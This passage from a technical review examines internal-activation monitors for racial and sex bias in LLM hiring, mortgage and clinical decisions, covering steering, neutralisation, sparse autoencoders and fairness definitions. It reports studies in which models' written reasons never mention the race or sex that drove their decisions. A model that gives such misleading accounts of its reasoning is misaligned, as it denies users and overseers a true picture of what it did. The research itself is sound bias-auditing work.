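The index is the share of the variation in outputs that *x* accounts for on its own. If credit history accounts for 33% before steering and 20% after, the edit has disturbed the model's use of credit history. In the credit task the shares barely moved, which is encouraging. But the index assumes that applicants' other characteristics are independent of each other, and because it describes a whole set of applicants, it can't rule out entanglement in an individual applicant's case.

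### Activations the model never produces

An edited activation may be one that no real application would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a circle in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all real activations lie on or inside a circle of radius 1 centred at (0, 0), with one application at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1). Combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre, even though each coordinate is realistic on its own. They found such departures in practice with mean-difference edits and distributed alignment search.

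Some departures are harmless because they have no effect on later layers. Others activate parts of the network that real inputs leave idle, and the output then reflects the edit more than the model's normal behaviour. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) constructs an example in which one hidden unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output, while another is connected to the output but stays constant on real inputs. A swap along the direction halfway between them copies variation from the disconnected unit into the constant one, and the output changes just as it would if the swap had been made on the unit the model actually uses.

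The recommended check is to remove the disconnected part of the direction and repeat the swap. If the effect stays about the same, this illusion is unlikely. Researchers can also compare how much real examples vary along each part. A difference of means is less prone to this illusion than a learned direction, because a unit that never varies adds nothing to the difference between groups. Using it may still produce unrealistic activations, since few applicants have names midway between clearly male and clearly female ones. An employer could compare the edited activations with those from real résumés that give no indication of sex, and distrust the score when the two differ greatly.

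### Other layers can compensate

Models often hold the same information in several places. Suppose the monitor neutralises sex at layer 20, removing a contribution of −0.6, but layer 25 infers sex again from the applicant's name and contributes −0.5. The margin then rises by only 0.1, and the monitor reports weak reliance even though sex had lowered the margin by much more. So a small effect at one layer is poor evidence that a decision was fair.

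Editing every layer, as Karvonen and Marks do, blocks most of these second routes. But each added edit might also disturb legitimate computation or push the activations to unrealistic values. A sensible compromise would be to edit one layer, then several, and check whether the estimate stabilizes.

### Choosing neutral

The midpoint between men and women is only one possible neutral point. Marshall and colleagues measure from the average of one group, and Cyberey and colleagues measure from the average of texts not strongly associated with either. The choice of neutral point can determine whether the monitor raises an alarm.

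If the men's and women's averages are 4.0 apart, Applicant A, who is 2.0 from the midpoint, is 4.0 from the men's average. With the men's average as the baseline, her sex contributed −1.2, and removing that contribution raises her margin to +1.0. Suppose instead that the job is in nursing and the baseline is where résumés without names sit, which is close to the women's side because the model associates nursing with women. If A is only 0.5 from that baseline, her sex contributed −0.15, her margin becomes −0.05 and she is still rejected. Applicant B is rejected whether the baseline is the midpoint, the men's average or the résumés without names.

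Each answer compares A with someone different, so none is simply wrong. Using the men's average comes closest to showing how the model would have scored her as a man, while the nameless average represents an application that doesn't mention sex. An employer has to choose a comparison before it sees the results. It could also require an alarm to occur under more than one comparison, but it would then miss some real cases.

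### Proxies and counterfactual fairness

The calculations so far change the model's representation of sex and leave the rest of the résumé alone. But sex or race may already have affected the rest of the résumé, through schooling, job offers or time out of work. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, try to include these effects. Their definition calls a predictor Ŷ counterfactually fair if, for a person with protected attribute *A* = *a* and other characteristics *X* = *x*,

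P(Ŷ(*A* ← *a*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(Ŷ(*A* ← *a*′) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

for every outcome *y* and every other possible value *a*′. The arrow means setting the attribute to that value and letting all of its consequences follow. In words, the prediction should have the same probabilities in the real world and in a world where the same person belonged to another group.

One of their examples is car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. People of one race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive than other drivers and have no more accidents. An insurer that charges extra for red cars will overcharge people of that race, even if it never records race. To test this, an analyst infers how aggressive a driver is from what is known about them, changes the driver's race, and then recomputes the colour of the car and the premium. The premium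 changes, so the pricing is unfair.

An internal monitor could miss this. If the pricing model contains no representation of race but charges more for red cars, neutralising race doesn't change the price, so measured reliance is zero even though the model is counterfactually unfair. A matched-pair test that changed a driver's name and kept the car red would miss it too. Kusner and colleagues describe randomising names on job applications as an intervention on "race perception", one aspect of race, and neutralising changes roughly the same aspect inside the model.

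Counterfactual fairness catches more, but it requires a causal model that specifies which characteristics race affects, and how. Kusner and colleagues accept that data can never fully test the model's assumptions, even with experiments on every variable. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) objects that applying the definition also requires choosing which imaginary worlds count as closest to ours. For example, someone has to decide whether an applicant of another race would have grown up in the same town or gone to the same school.

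The standard can also exclude most useful information. The simplest way to satisfy it is to use only inputs that the attribute does not affect, and there may be hardly any. In a law-school example, Kusner and colleagues judged that race and sex affected both entrance-test scores and earlier grades, so they used neither directly and inferred an underlying "knowledge" variable. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) notes that even study time and previous health care can depend on protected attributes, and argues that the definition comes close to requiring equal outcomes across groups. The standard is too demanding for a live monitor. Reliance is more practical to measure, as long as nobody takes a low reading as proof that proxies are harmless.

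### Proxy use

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, offer a definition much closer to what a monitor can compute. A program has proxy use of race if some intermediate step in it is both strongly associated with race and influential on the result. They measure association between the intermediate result *X* and the attribute *Z* by

*d*(*X*, *Z*) = 1 − (H(*X* | *Z*) + H(*Z* | *X*)) / H(*X*, *Z*)

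where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The value is 1 when each determines the other and 0 when they are unrelated. Influence is the probability that the outcome changes when *X* takes the value it has for a randomly chosen other person. Proxy use requires the association to reach a threshold ε and the influence to reach a threshold δ.

In a hypothetical town with four equally common postcodes, every resident is White in two and Black in the other two. A lender that approves only the two White postcodes has an intermediate step with association 1 and influence ½. A lender that approves one postcode of each kind also has influence ½, but its association with race is 0. Both lenders use postcodes equally, but only the first uses them as a proxy for race. Datta and colleagues also describe a lender that hides its preference by offering loans to people elsewhere who have shown little interest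 and will probably decline. Race and approval are then unrelated overall, but the step that sorts applicants by race still affects the result, so inspecting the program can reveal it.

Association has to run in both directions because a one-way test would flag nearly every model. With enough inputs, almost any model has the information to predict race.

Inside a language model, a probe can roughly measure association and a swap can roughly measure influence. The search is less complete than that of Datta and colleagues, who can test every sub-expression in a decision tree or a regression. A neural network has no list of sub-expressions to work through, so a monitor checks only the directions its builders thought to include.

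### When the effect runs through a college

Karvonen and Marks tested proxies for race by removing names from résumés and adding membership in a college's alumni network. The colleges were Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are predominantly White. This test does not settle whether an effect of the college name counts as reliance on race.

A college name's effect on the score depends on race if the name changes the model's representation of race and that change alters the score, but not if the model responds only to the college's prestige or location. A monitor can estimate how much of the effect depends on race by measuring it twice, once normally and once with the race representation held neutral. Suppose replacing Howard with Georgetown changes the margin by 0.5 in the first measurement and 0.1 in the second. Then about 0.4 of the change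 came through the race representation and the other 0.1 came through something else.

Karvonen and Marks used similar reasoning. They acknowledge that a college signals prestige, region and academic focus as well as race. Their best evidence for a racial effect is that the gap shrank when they neutralised a race direction built from separate data. However, the race direction may also contain some information about prestige, and this entanglement limits the argument.

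The definitions differ on whether the remaining 0.1 counts as reliance on race. Under counterfactual fairness, it counts if race influenced where the applicant went to college, unless the analyst decided in advance to allow that path. Under the proxy-use definition, it counts only if the step that produces it is closely associated with race, and a person must then judge whether the use is acceptable. A monitor should therefore report an effect through the race representation as reliance and leave any other effect to an audit of the whole applicant pool.

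### Sex differences in triage

In medicine, a neutral result can be the wrong standard. If a young woman arrives with abdominal pain, a model should account for possible ectopic pregnancy, and neutralising her sex might lower her priority. The monitor would then correctly report decisive reliance on sex, even though the model's original decision was right. The edit could also make the patient's information incoherent. If the nurse's notes mention a positive pregnancy test, a patient of neutral sex would be unlike any in the model's training data.

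Cyberey and colleagues avoided this problem in their medical test by discarding questions where biological sex could affect the clinical outcome. A hospital must triage every patient, so it could instead restrict alarms to complaints for which clinicians agree that sex should not matter, such as a simple cut to the hand. However, this would leave many serious cases unmonitored.

The framework can also require the model's sensitivity to a concept to exceed a threshold instead of staying below one. For abdominal pain, a hospital could specify a range within which sex should affect urgency and flag cases outside it, including those where the model ignored sex. Clinicians would have to set these ranges for each complaint using evidence from outside the model, because historical triage decisions may contain the bias the hospital wants to find.

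## What happens to decisions when the attribute is changed inside the model?

Changing a model's internal representation of race or sex can change its decisions. In hiring tests, neutralising both attributes nearly eliminated the gaps in interview rates. In a mortgage test, pushing the representation far along the race direction turned almost all approvals of applicants with White-associated names into refusals, although the model normally approved both racial groups equally often. In medical tests, switching off race-related features hardly affected a clear racial gap.

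These results differ partly because the researchers changed the activations by very different amounts. Removing what an applicant's own name added is evidence about that applicant, while adding forty times as much shows only what the model could be made to do.

### Removing a real gap in hiring

Karvonen and Marks took 111 real IT résumés and gave each one names typical of Black or White men and women. They also wrote or borrowed four instructions against bias, ranging from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs on fair hiring. With a bare prompt, any of these instructions seemed to work, and the study's four downloadable models had racial gaps in interview rates of about 2% or less.

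The researchers then made the prompt more like one an employer might write by adding the company's name, the job's location, a description of the company's culture from its careers page and, in some runs, an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps returned, even with the same anti-bias instructions. With Meta's description, the racial gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2% to 11%. The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6% to 9% when they answered only Yes or No. Asking the commercial models to reason briefly before answering removed the gap, but adding the top-10% instruction brought it back.

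The largest gap averaged over the four instructions was 12%, but some single combinations of model, company and instruction reached 15%. The gaps consistently favoured Black and female candidates. To test whether the language about diversity on Meta's careers page contributed to this, Karvonen and Marks deleted it and ran the commercial models again. The gaps stayed about the same size.

In the four downloadable models, they then neutralised the directions for race and sex at every layer and token. They had computed these directions from short invented scenarios about hiring, credit and similar decisions, rather than from the résumés. The gaps typically fell below 1% and never exceeded 2.5%. The edit also removed most of the gap in the college test, where models had favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse.

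This is the best evidence so far that an internal measurement can detect actual reliance. Because the edit only moves an application back to the midpoint, a gap that disappears suggests that the model was using those directions, or something closely tied to them, in its ordinary decisions.

The edit had side effects, though. The table gives each model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the share of candidates it accepted under realistic prompts.

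| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The edit reduced general ability only slightly, except in Gemma-3 12B. The shifts in acceptance rates are a bigger problem for a monitor. Karvonen and Marks attribute them mainly to the correction of bias, but that cannot explain all of the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B. Raising every group to the rate of the most favoured one, Black women, would have raised the average by roughly half the racial gap plus half the sex gap, or 12 points if both gaps were at the study's maximum of 12%. The edit must also have raised acceptance rates for some other reason. Perhaps the résumés as a whole lay to one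 side of the midpoint used for the edit, which came from a different kind of text.

A monitor that used this edit on Gemma-3 12B would therefore report decisive reliance for at least 13.5% of applicants, many of them wrongly. One remedy would be to measure the average shift across all groups beforehand and subtract it from each applicant's result. If neutralising raises everyone's margin by about 0.3 and one applicant's margin rises by 0.4, only about 0.1 of that rise might be due to race or sex.

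### Reasons that never mention race

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasons for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, in conditions where the outcomes were clearly biased, and found no mention of race or sex. They then looked closely at Claude 4 Sonnet's explanations for the 63 résumés on which its decision flipped, since that model had learned to reason at length before answering. None mentioned either attribute.

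In one case, the model received the same résumé under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. Both explanations listed the candidate's long experience as a strength and the military background and unpolished format as concerns. The model described Williams as "interview-worthy despite some format issues" but gave the format and military background as reasons to reject Baker. A recruiter who read either explanation alone would probably find it reasonable.

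Because the neutralising experiments used other models, the study does not show whether an internal monitor would have caught those 63 cases.

### Equal approvals in mortgage lending

Tripathy and Buckmann, by contrast, started with a model that had no gap to remove. They asked Gemma-3-12B to act as a mortgage underwriter and answer A for approve or B for deny, given each applicant's name, credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county. It approved more applications as credit scores rose, so it was responding to credit risk. Its approval rates and margins were about the same for Black-associated and White-associated names.

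The distance between the two groups' average activations grew across the layers, which Tripathy and Buckmann interpret as the model amplifying a racial signal that it then suppresses. But most of the growth after layer 24 reflects activations getting larger overall, since the distance was about 1% of their size at both layer 24 and layer 46.

At the last layer, the difference dropped from about 1,200 to about 8, which the paper interprets as a final fail-safe. The drop may instead come from rescaling. Language models usually rescale their activations just before producing an answer, which shrinks every difference, whether or not it relates to race. The activations of paired applications also became slightly less similar at that layer, whereas removing race should have made them more similar.

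The researchers tested whether the racial difference could affect decisions, using 100 pairs of applications. The model had approved 32 of the applications with White-associated names. The researchers pushed those 32 towards the Black-associated side by adding a multiple of the average difference between the groups at one layer at a time. Pushes in early and late layers had little effect. In layers 18 to 24, a push of forty times the average difference turned almost all 32 approvals into refusals.

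Tripathy and Buckmann also tried the other combinations, pushing approved applicants with Black-associated names towards the White-associated side and refused applicants from each group towards the other. Few decisions changed. They call this pattern an asymmetric latent bias and argue that tests of outputs alone would never reveal it.

Some of the asymmetry is to be expected. If moving towards the Black-associated side lowers the margin, moving the other way raises it, so approved applications stay approved. Refusals could flip to approvals, but the model refused 73% of applications, many of them presumably by a wide margin because of poor credit scores. Comparing changes in the margin would be fairer than counting flips.

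The pattern also differed between models. Qwen2.5-14B likewise approved both groups about equally, but steering it worked best in later layers and most affected applicants with Black-associated names. Steering did not reliably flip decisions in Llama-3.1-8B. At the layers where it had any effect, the model put less than half of its probability on the two permitted answers, a sign that steering had made it incoherent.

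### The cross-layer and placebo tests

Since steering in Gemma's late layers did nothing, the large racial difference there might have been noise. Tripathy and Buckmann tested this by adding the average difference from layer 46 at layer 24, where the model was sensitive to steering. At ten times its original size, the added difference reversed all 32 approvals, so the late layers still carry something that the middle layers can respond to. The difference at layer 46 is much longer than the one at layer 24, so multiplying it by ten may give as large a push as multiplying the layer 24 difference by forty. The result therefore doesn't show that the late signal is four times as potent.

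The placebo test used pairs of names from the same racial group to check that race mattered, and not just any change of name. The differences within each group were much smaller than those between groups, and steering with them flipped far fewer decisions, which supports a racial interpretation. But both kinds of difference were scaled by the same multiple, so the within-group steering was also weaker, and the test partly compares strong steering with weak steering. A better placebo would scale the within-group difference to the same length as the between-group one before adding it.

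### What a forty-fold push can show

In the mortgage study, changing the applicant's name tests the attribute's effect at its natural strength. Of about 409 approvals for applicants with White-associated names, only 12 (3%) became refusals after the name change. A forty-fold push on the attribute inside the model reversed nearly all the approvals on which the researchers tried it.

Both can be true. Suppose the natural difference between the groups lowers an applicant's margin by 0.05. If the effect is linear, steering by forty times that difference lowers the margin by 2.0. An application approved with a margin of +1.5 would then be rejected under steering, but changing only the name would leave its margin at +1.45. An alarm based on the steering result would be wrong about this applicant and about almost every other approved applicant in the test.

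The effect may not grow linearly either. If a difference is 1% of the size of the activations, multiplying it by 40 makes it 40% of their size. If this larger change is roughly at right angles to the original activations, the cosine similarity between the original and changed activations falls from 1, meaning the same direction, to about 0.93. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), which studied how models state their confidence, found that about 95% of pairs of a Gemma 3 model's activations from different inputs had a similarity of at least 0.997. The task was different, so the comparison is rough, but 0.93 looks far outside anything a real mortgage application would produce. The interventions in that study kept the similarity above 0.99 and changed the length of the activations by no more than about 10%.

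Grant and colleagues use a small example with four activations and two classes to show how an unrealistic edit can flip a decision. Real examples of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One unit in the next layer adds the first two numbers, subtracts the last two, and outputs the result only if it is above zero. The result is zero or less for all four real examples, so the unit does not activate.

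The difference between the two class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first example of class B gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The silent unit now outputs 0.5, which by itself changes the network's answer to A. Because the edit worked through a unit that plays no part in any real decision, it does not confirm that the direction controls the decision. When Grant and colleagues moved the edited activations back into the range spanned by real examples of class A, the answer no longer changed.

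The example uses the difference at its natural size, so even a small edit is not automatically safe. Larger edits carry more risk. Tripathy and Buckmann checked whether the model still chose between A and B, which shows only that it was still answering, not that it was answering in its usual way.

Steering can still help locate the layers where race could affect a decision, and suggest how much harm could result if a new prompt or further training changed how the model uses race. Tripathy and Buckmann are largely concerned with this risk. But a monitor of individual decisions has to measure what the model did with each application.

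### Sparse autoencoders

The experiments so far used directions computed from two groups. A sparse autoencoder needs no groups. It is a small second network that learns to describe a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a long list, and researchers call the items features or latents. In its basic form it computes

*z* = ReLU(*E* *h* + *c*)

*h* ≈ *D* *z* + *b*

where *h* is the activations, *z* holds one number for each feature, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each column of *D* is the direction that belongs to one feature. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *c* and *b* to minimise

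‖*h* − (*D* *z* + *b*)‖² + λ Σ *z*

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises active features, with a weight set by λ, so most of *z* is zero for any given input. Ideally, each feature then stands for one recognisable concept. An auditor could look for a feature that means "African-American", see when it is active, and set it to zero to find out whether the answer changes.

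That would suit a monitor very well, because a reviewer could see a named concept and not just a score.

### A race feature in clinical notes

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, tried this on two small Gemma-2 models, with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They ran existing sparse autoencoders, each with about 16,000 features, on hospital discharge summaries for patients recorded as Black or White. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. They then trained a logistic regression to predict each patient's race from every feature's highest activation in the summary.

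In both models, the most predictive feature was one for African-American ethnicity. Used alone, it gave an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger. Both scores are well above chance, considering how rarely the notes mention race, but the feature would make a poor detector.

The feature responded to words for Black identity and to conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It also responded to mentions of cocaine, incarceration, gunshot wounds and an altercation with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar feature in gpt-oss-20b, a downloadable OpenAI model. So the models associate Black patients with crime and drugs, and a monitor that used this feature to detect Black patients could also fire on a White patient with a history of cocaine use.

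Feature labels are not reliable across fields either. One feature was labelled as vehicle maintenance in a public catalogue, but in the discharge summaries it responded to heart-valve replacements. Another, labelled as highway development, responded to bypasses and other blood-flow terms. Ahsan and Wallace had a language model write new labels from clinical text. An employer would probably need to do the same with résumés.

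### Belligerence

Because the race feature responded to violence, Ahsan and Wallace tested whether strengthening it would make a model predict violence. They gave the models 500 summaries of hospital stays and asked them to state the patient's race, say whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and explain. Strengthening the feature raised the share of Yes answers to the risk question by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Features for White patients changed that share by −1 point in the smaller model and +9 in the larger.

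None of the explanations included race as a reason, even though the patient was usually identified as Black at the top of the answer. In one example, the reasons given were stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition.

The strengths here were 0.03 and 0.06 times the highest activation of any feature on that input. These values and the factor of forty are on different scales, so their sizes can't be compared. It matters whether the feature ever gets that strong in ordinary notes about Black patients, but the researchers did not choose the strengths on that basis. They tried values from 0.01 to 5 and kept the one that gave the most Yes answers relative to perplexity, which rises as the text becomes less natural. Choosing a strength this way tends to favor values that produce many Yes answers.

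The comparison with White patients is also uneven. Ahsan and Wallace found no suitable feature for White patients in the middle layers, because the candidates there also responded to phrases like "white blood cell", so they used later layers and, in the larger model, a strength of 0.9. The experiment is good evidence that the models contain a damaging association, but it does not show how much race raises the predicted risk for a real patient.

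### When switching the features off changes little

Setting the race feature to zero worked well on a simple task. When asked to invent a patient with a history of cocaine abuse, the smaller model made the patient Black 88% of the time. Telling the model to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and setting the feature to zero reduced it to 46%. The results were similar for high blood pressure in pregnancy and, in the larger model, for uterine fibroids.

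Ahsan and Wallace then tested tasks closer to clinical work. They inserted the patient's race, either African-American or White, into real notes and asked the models whether the patient was at risk of a given condition. They also used written cases in which every patient should receive pain relief. All the racial gaps in the table are statistically significant. To try to remove them, the researchers switched off every race-related feature they could find, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger.

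| Task | Model | Yes-minus-No score, Black minus White | Change in score with race features off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of cocaine abuse | 2B | +0.15 | 0.8% |
| Risk of high blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | +0.18 | 1.1% |
| Risk of uterine fibroids | 9B | +0.51 | 2.9% |
| Pain relief | 2B | +0.17 | 0.01% |
| Pain relief | 9B | −0.20 | 0.3% |

The racial gap shrank by 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for high blood pressure, and stayed the same in the other three tasks. Switching the features off in five layers at once was no better. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five tasks, though for cocaine abuse it over-corrected and made the model more likely to say Yes for White patients. For pain relief, the two models were biased in opposite directions, with the smaller one favouring Black patients.

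The matched pairs show that the score depended on race, because nothing else in the notes had changed. A monitor that computed a reliance score from those race features would have missed this dependence, because the reliance score would have been close to zero.

### Why single features miss race

Ahsan and Wallace suspect that in realistic notes, race is spread over many features and mixed with clinical concepts. Tripathy and Buckmann had a similar difficulty with mortgages. They applied autoencoders with about 16,000 features at four layers of Gemma-3 and looked for features whose activity differed between Black-associated and White-associated names, after accounting for the financial details. The features they found had no evident connection with race, and they suggest that either the signal is spread out or the autoencoders had too few features to isolate it.

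Two other studies support the first explanation. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, searched three models for individual units associated with race and ethnicity. The units varied between models, and many responded to geography, language or surnames. Reversing the units' contributions and amplifying them about fivefold changed some biased predictions, but substantial effects remained. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) reports that a patient's sex is stored in a fairly narrow part of the model, while race is more dispersed. Editing a single layer had less effect for race than for sex, and editing several neighbouring layers together worked better. A monitor for sex may therefore be easier to build than one for race.

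A direction computed from group averages works better when the signal is dispersed, because it adds up small differences across all of the activations, even if no single activation represents race. That may be part of why Karvonen and Marks succeeded where the autoencoders failed, although they also used different models and a different task, and edited every layer. The group direction is the safer choice for a first monitor. An autoencoder could then help show what else the direction contains.

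Karvonen and Marks also tested whether autoencoders could predict which models would show bias under realistic prompts. They had models screen résumés with simple prompts, which produced little bias, and estimated how much each autoencoder feature contributed to the answer. Models with more race-related or sex-related features among the most influential seemed to show larger gaps between groups later, under realistic prompts. But Karvonen and Marks drew no firm conclusion, because there were few models and many ways to run the analysis, and an attempt to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

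### Two scores for each decision

Mistral's jump from 2% to 11% is the clearest case for scoring presence and reliance separately. Only the description of the employer and the job changed between the two conditions, while the résumés and names stayed the same. A probe for race would presumably have detected it about equally well in both, so no threshold on the probe's output could have separated the nearly even decisions from the biased ones.

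Other representations can differ between groups without affecting the result. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) built a direction for expertise from statements by self-described experts and novices. They then changed only the stated race, sex or income of users asking work-related questions. The model's internal estimate of the user's expertise shifted, but the difficulty of the language in its answers mostly did not vary with race or sex, though it did vary with income.

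Fuentes and Mueller also tested hiring, on 111 résumés like those in the earlier study. Steering the smallest model towards expertise raised its hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and steering it away from expertise lowered the rate to 24.8%. Without steering, the rates for Black and White men and women all lay between 46.8% and 50.5%, with no significant differences. They conclude that tests of behaviour underestimate bias. Their hiring data support a narrower claim, that changing the model's internal representation of expertise can change who gets hired. The internal expertise readings did not differ significantly between the groups either, so these data give no sign that race or sex altered that representation.

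Wang and colleagues avoided the problem of steering strength by changing a candidate's stated sex, race or disability in the input rather than editing the activations. They then measured how far the model's activations moved towards choosing that candidate. For Olmo-3-32B, they compared the versions before and after training to follow instructions. The effect of this training was near zero in the early layers and appeared only deeper in the model, reaching +0.267 for women, +0.440 for Black candidates and −0.083 for disabled candidates at the final layer. Early layers may therefore be suitable for reading an attribute but not for judging how the model uses it.

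A monitor should record both how strongly the attribute is present in the activations and how much the margin changes when the monitor neutralises it. Most of the mortgage applications would probably show a strong presence and almost no change, and those decisions can be released. If the margin changes a great deal although the attribute is barely present, the edit is suspect, because neutralising the attribute should have had little effect. If both the presence and the change are small, the monitor may be reading the wrong features, as happened with the race features in the clinical notes. Only tests with matched pairs, run on the same kind of case before deployment, can show how often that happens.

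## Do the measurements hold up when the data or the model changes?

The measurements hold up under some changes but not others. Directions computed from invented scenarios worked on real résumés, but a race representation learned from one format of college application failed when the same facts appeared as a bulleted list. Probes built for other purposes have lost accuracy on longer texts and after routine updates to the model. A monitor that does well on an employer's test set may therefore give wrong readings once deployed.

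### What changes after launch

Suppose an employer builds a monitor using two-page IT résumés written in English. A year later, the employer is also hiring nurses and drivers. An online form has replaced the résumé, candidates attach references that make their files ten times longer, and some apply in Spanish. A recruitment campaign has brought in applicants whose names never appeared in the test data. Someone has rewritten the prompt, and the supplier has updated the model. Each of these is a distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build the monitor and the data it is used on. Lenders and hospitals would face similar shifts, such as a new loan product or a new template for nurses' notes.

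A shift can make the measurement wrong in several ways. The old attribute direction may no longer separate men from women. The direction may still be right but the midpoint wrong, so every applicant seems to fall on the same side. Or both may be right but scores may be higher overall on the new form, so the old threshold sets off too many alarms.

A shift can also change how much the model actually relies on the attribute. For example, a description of the employer raised Mistral's racial gap from 2% to 11%. In such a case, a higher reading from the monitor is correct, and recalibrating the monitor to remove it would be a mistake.

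### A race subspace that failed on a bulleted list

Nguyen and Tan tested whether a race representation found in one kind of decision works in another. They had two small downloadable models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, judge invented applicants to 20 universities and for 40 types of job. Each college applicant's profile listed a name, grade average, number of clubs and number of strong recommendation letters, and the model answered Yes or No. Gemma admitted 62% of applicants with White-associated names and about 50% of those with Black-associated names. LLaMA hired 83% of applicants with Asian-associated names and 50% of those with White-associated names.

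To measure bias, they ran each set of qualifications *q* with an Asian, a Black, a Latino and a White name, and recorded each decision *D* as 1 or 0. Their score is the standard deviation of the four decisions, averaged over *N* profiles and multiplied by 100:

bias score = (100 / *N*) Σ σ(*D*(*q*, Asian), *D*(*q*, Black), *D*(*q*, Latino), *D*(*q*, White))

A profile contributes 0 if all four names get the same answer, 43 if one name gets a different answer from the other three, and 50 if the names split two and two. A score of 7.28 therefore means the name changed the answer for roughly 15% to 17% of profiles.

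Swapping two applicants' values in Gemma's best subspaces had the same effect on the answer as swapping their names for 85% of test pairs in admissions and 84% in hiring. LLaMA's best subspaces reached about 74%. Guessing would score about 50%, because Nguyen and Tan balanced the pairs. So even on the task it was trained for, Gemma's subspace gave the wrong answer for about one pair in seven.

They then neutralised race by replacing each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over all races. In Gemma, with a separate subspace for each task, this lowered the bias score from 13.54 to 5.75 in admissions and from 8.55 to 5.31 in hiring. Next they applied an admissions subspace, unchanged, in three new settings. As a control, they deleted a random subspace of the same size.

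| New setting for Gemma | Bias before | Bias after averaging | Accepted before | Accepted after averaging | Bias after deleting a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 7.28 | 2.67 | 65.6% | 69.8% | 3.95 |
| Admissions, bulleted list | 9.50 | 3.11 | 40.9% | 3.8% | 6.52 |
| Admissions, race stated | 22.32 | 4.83 | 53.6% | 74.1% | 23.03 |

Bias fell in every row, but only the hiring result counts as a success. With the bulleted list, the score fell because Gemma rejected almost everyone, and a model that treats everyone the same scores zero. With race stated, acceptances rose by 20 points. Replacing the entire layer with an average, which also removes differences in qualifications, lowered the bias almost as far, to 5.05.

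Even the hiring result is less impressive when compared with its control. Deleting a random subspace also removed almost half of the bias and left the same gap of 1.75 points between the most and least favoured groups.

The failures were also uneven. A subspace learned from bulleted lists transferred to ordinary sentences, lowering the bias score from 10.94 to 6.44 with little change in acceptances. Results were worse for LLaMA, where averaging in the admissions subspace made the model hire every applicant. Averaging in its own hiring subspace reversed the bias, raising the acceptance rate for White applicants from 50% to 84.5% and cutting the rate for Asian applicants from 83% to about 20%.

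Nguyen and Tan's swap test between tasks matters more for a monitor than any of these results. The admissions subspace did worse in hiring than hiring's own subspace, and the hiring subspace did little better than chance in admissions. They explain that a researcher can reduce bias by disturbing part of the race representation, whereas a swap has to insert the right value. A monitor's task is closer to the swap, which is harder, because it has to report the right number for each applicant, and the drop from 7.28 to 2.67 doesn't show that it could do that.

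### Why the résumé study got a better result

Karvonen and Marks knew of this failure and designed their experiment partly to test it. Several differences between the studies could explain why their directions transferred to real résumés.

One difference is the size of the models, which had 12 to 27 billion parameters instead of 2 or 3 billion. The small models were erratic to begin with. Telling Gemma that the prompt's writer did not support affirmative action made it reject every applicant, and asking LLaMA not to discriminate made it accept nearly all of them. Deleting a random subspace at layer 10 or 12 made Gemma reject everyone, but deleting one at layer 11 slightly raised acceptances in hiring. With a model this unstable, we may learn little about race from a failed edit.

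The edits also differed in size. Nguyen and Tan's subspace spanned about a quarter of Gemma's dimensions, so their edit was more likely to disturb the model's representation of the applicant's grades or change the format of its answer. Karvonen and Marks altered one direction per attribute, though at every layer and token.

How the subspace was trained may matter most. Nguyen and Tan worked at the last token, where the activations also contain the answer the model is about to give. Their search rewarded any subspace that changed the answer as required, so part of the subspace may encode the Yes or No answer rather than race. Averaging over that part would tend to push everyone towards the same answer, which is what happened with the bulleted list. An average difference between two groups is calculated without rewarding changes to the answer.

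Finally, the two studies defined success differently. Karvonen and Marks mainly measured gaps between groups' interview rates. By that standard the bulleted-list result nearly succeeds, since acceptance rates after averaging ranged only from 1.25% to 5.25%. Nguyen and Tan also required acceptances to stay about the same and the result to beat their controls. Under those rules, the 13.5-point rise in acceptances in Gemma-3 12B would have counted against the résumé study.

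Nobody appears to have varied these factors one at a time. Running the single-direction edit on Gemma 2B with Nguyen and Tan's prompts would be an easy way to separate the effect of the method from that of model size. For now, a direction computed from group averages is the better choice for a monitor, but the evidence that it transfers is about gaps between groups, not readings for individuals.

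### Names, stated race and dialect

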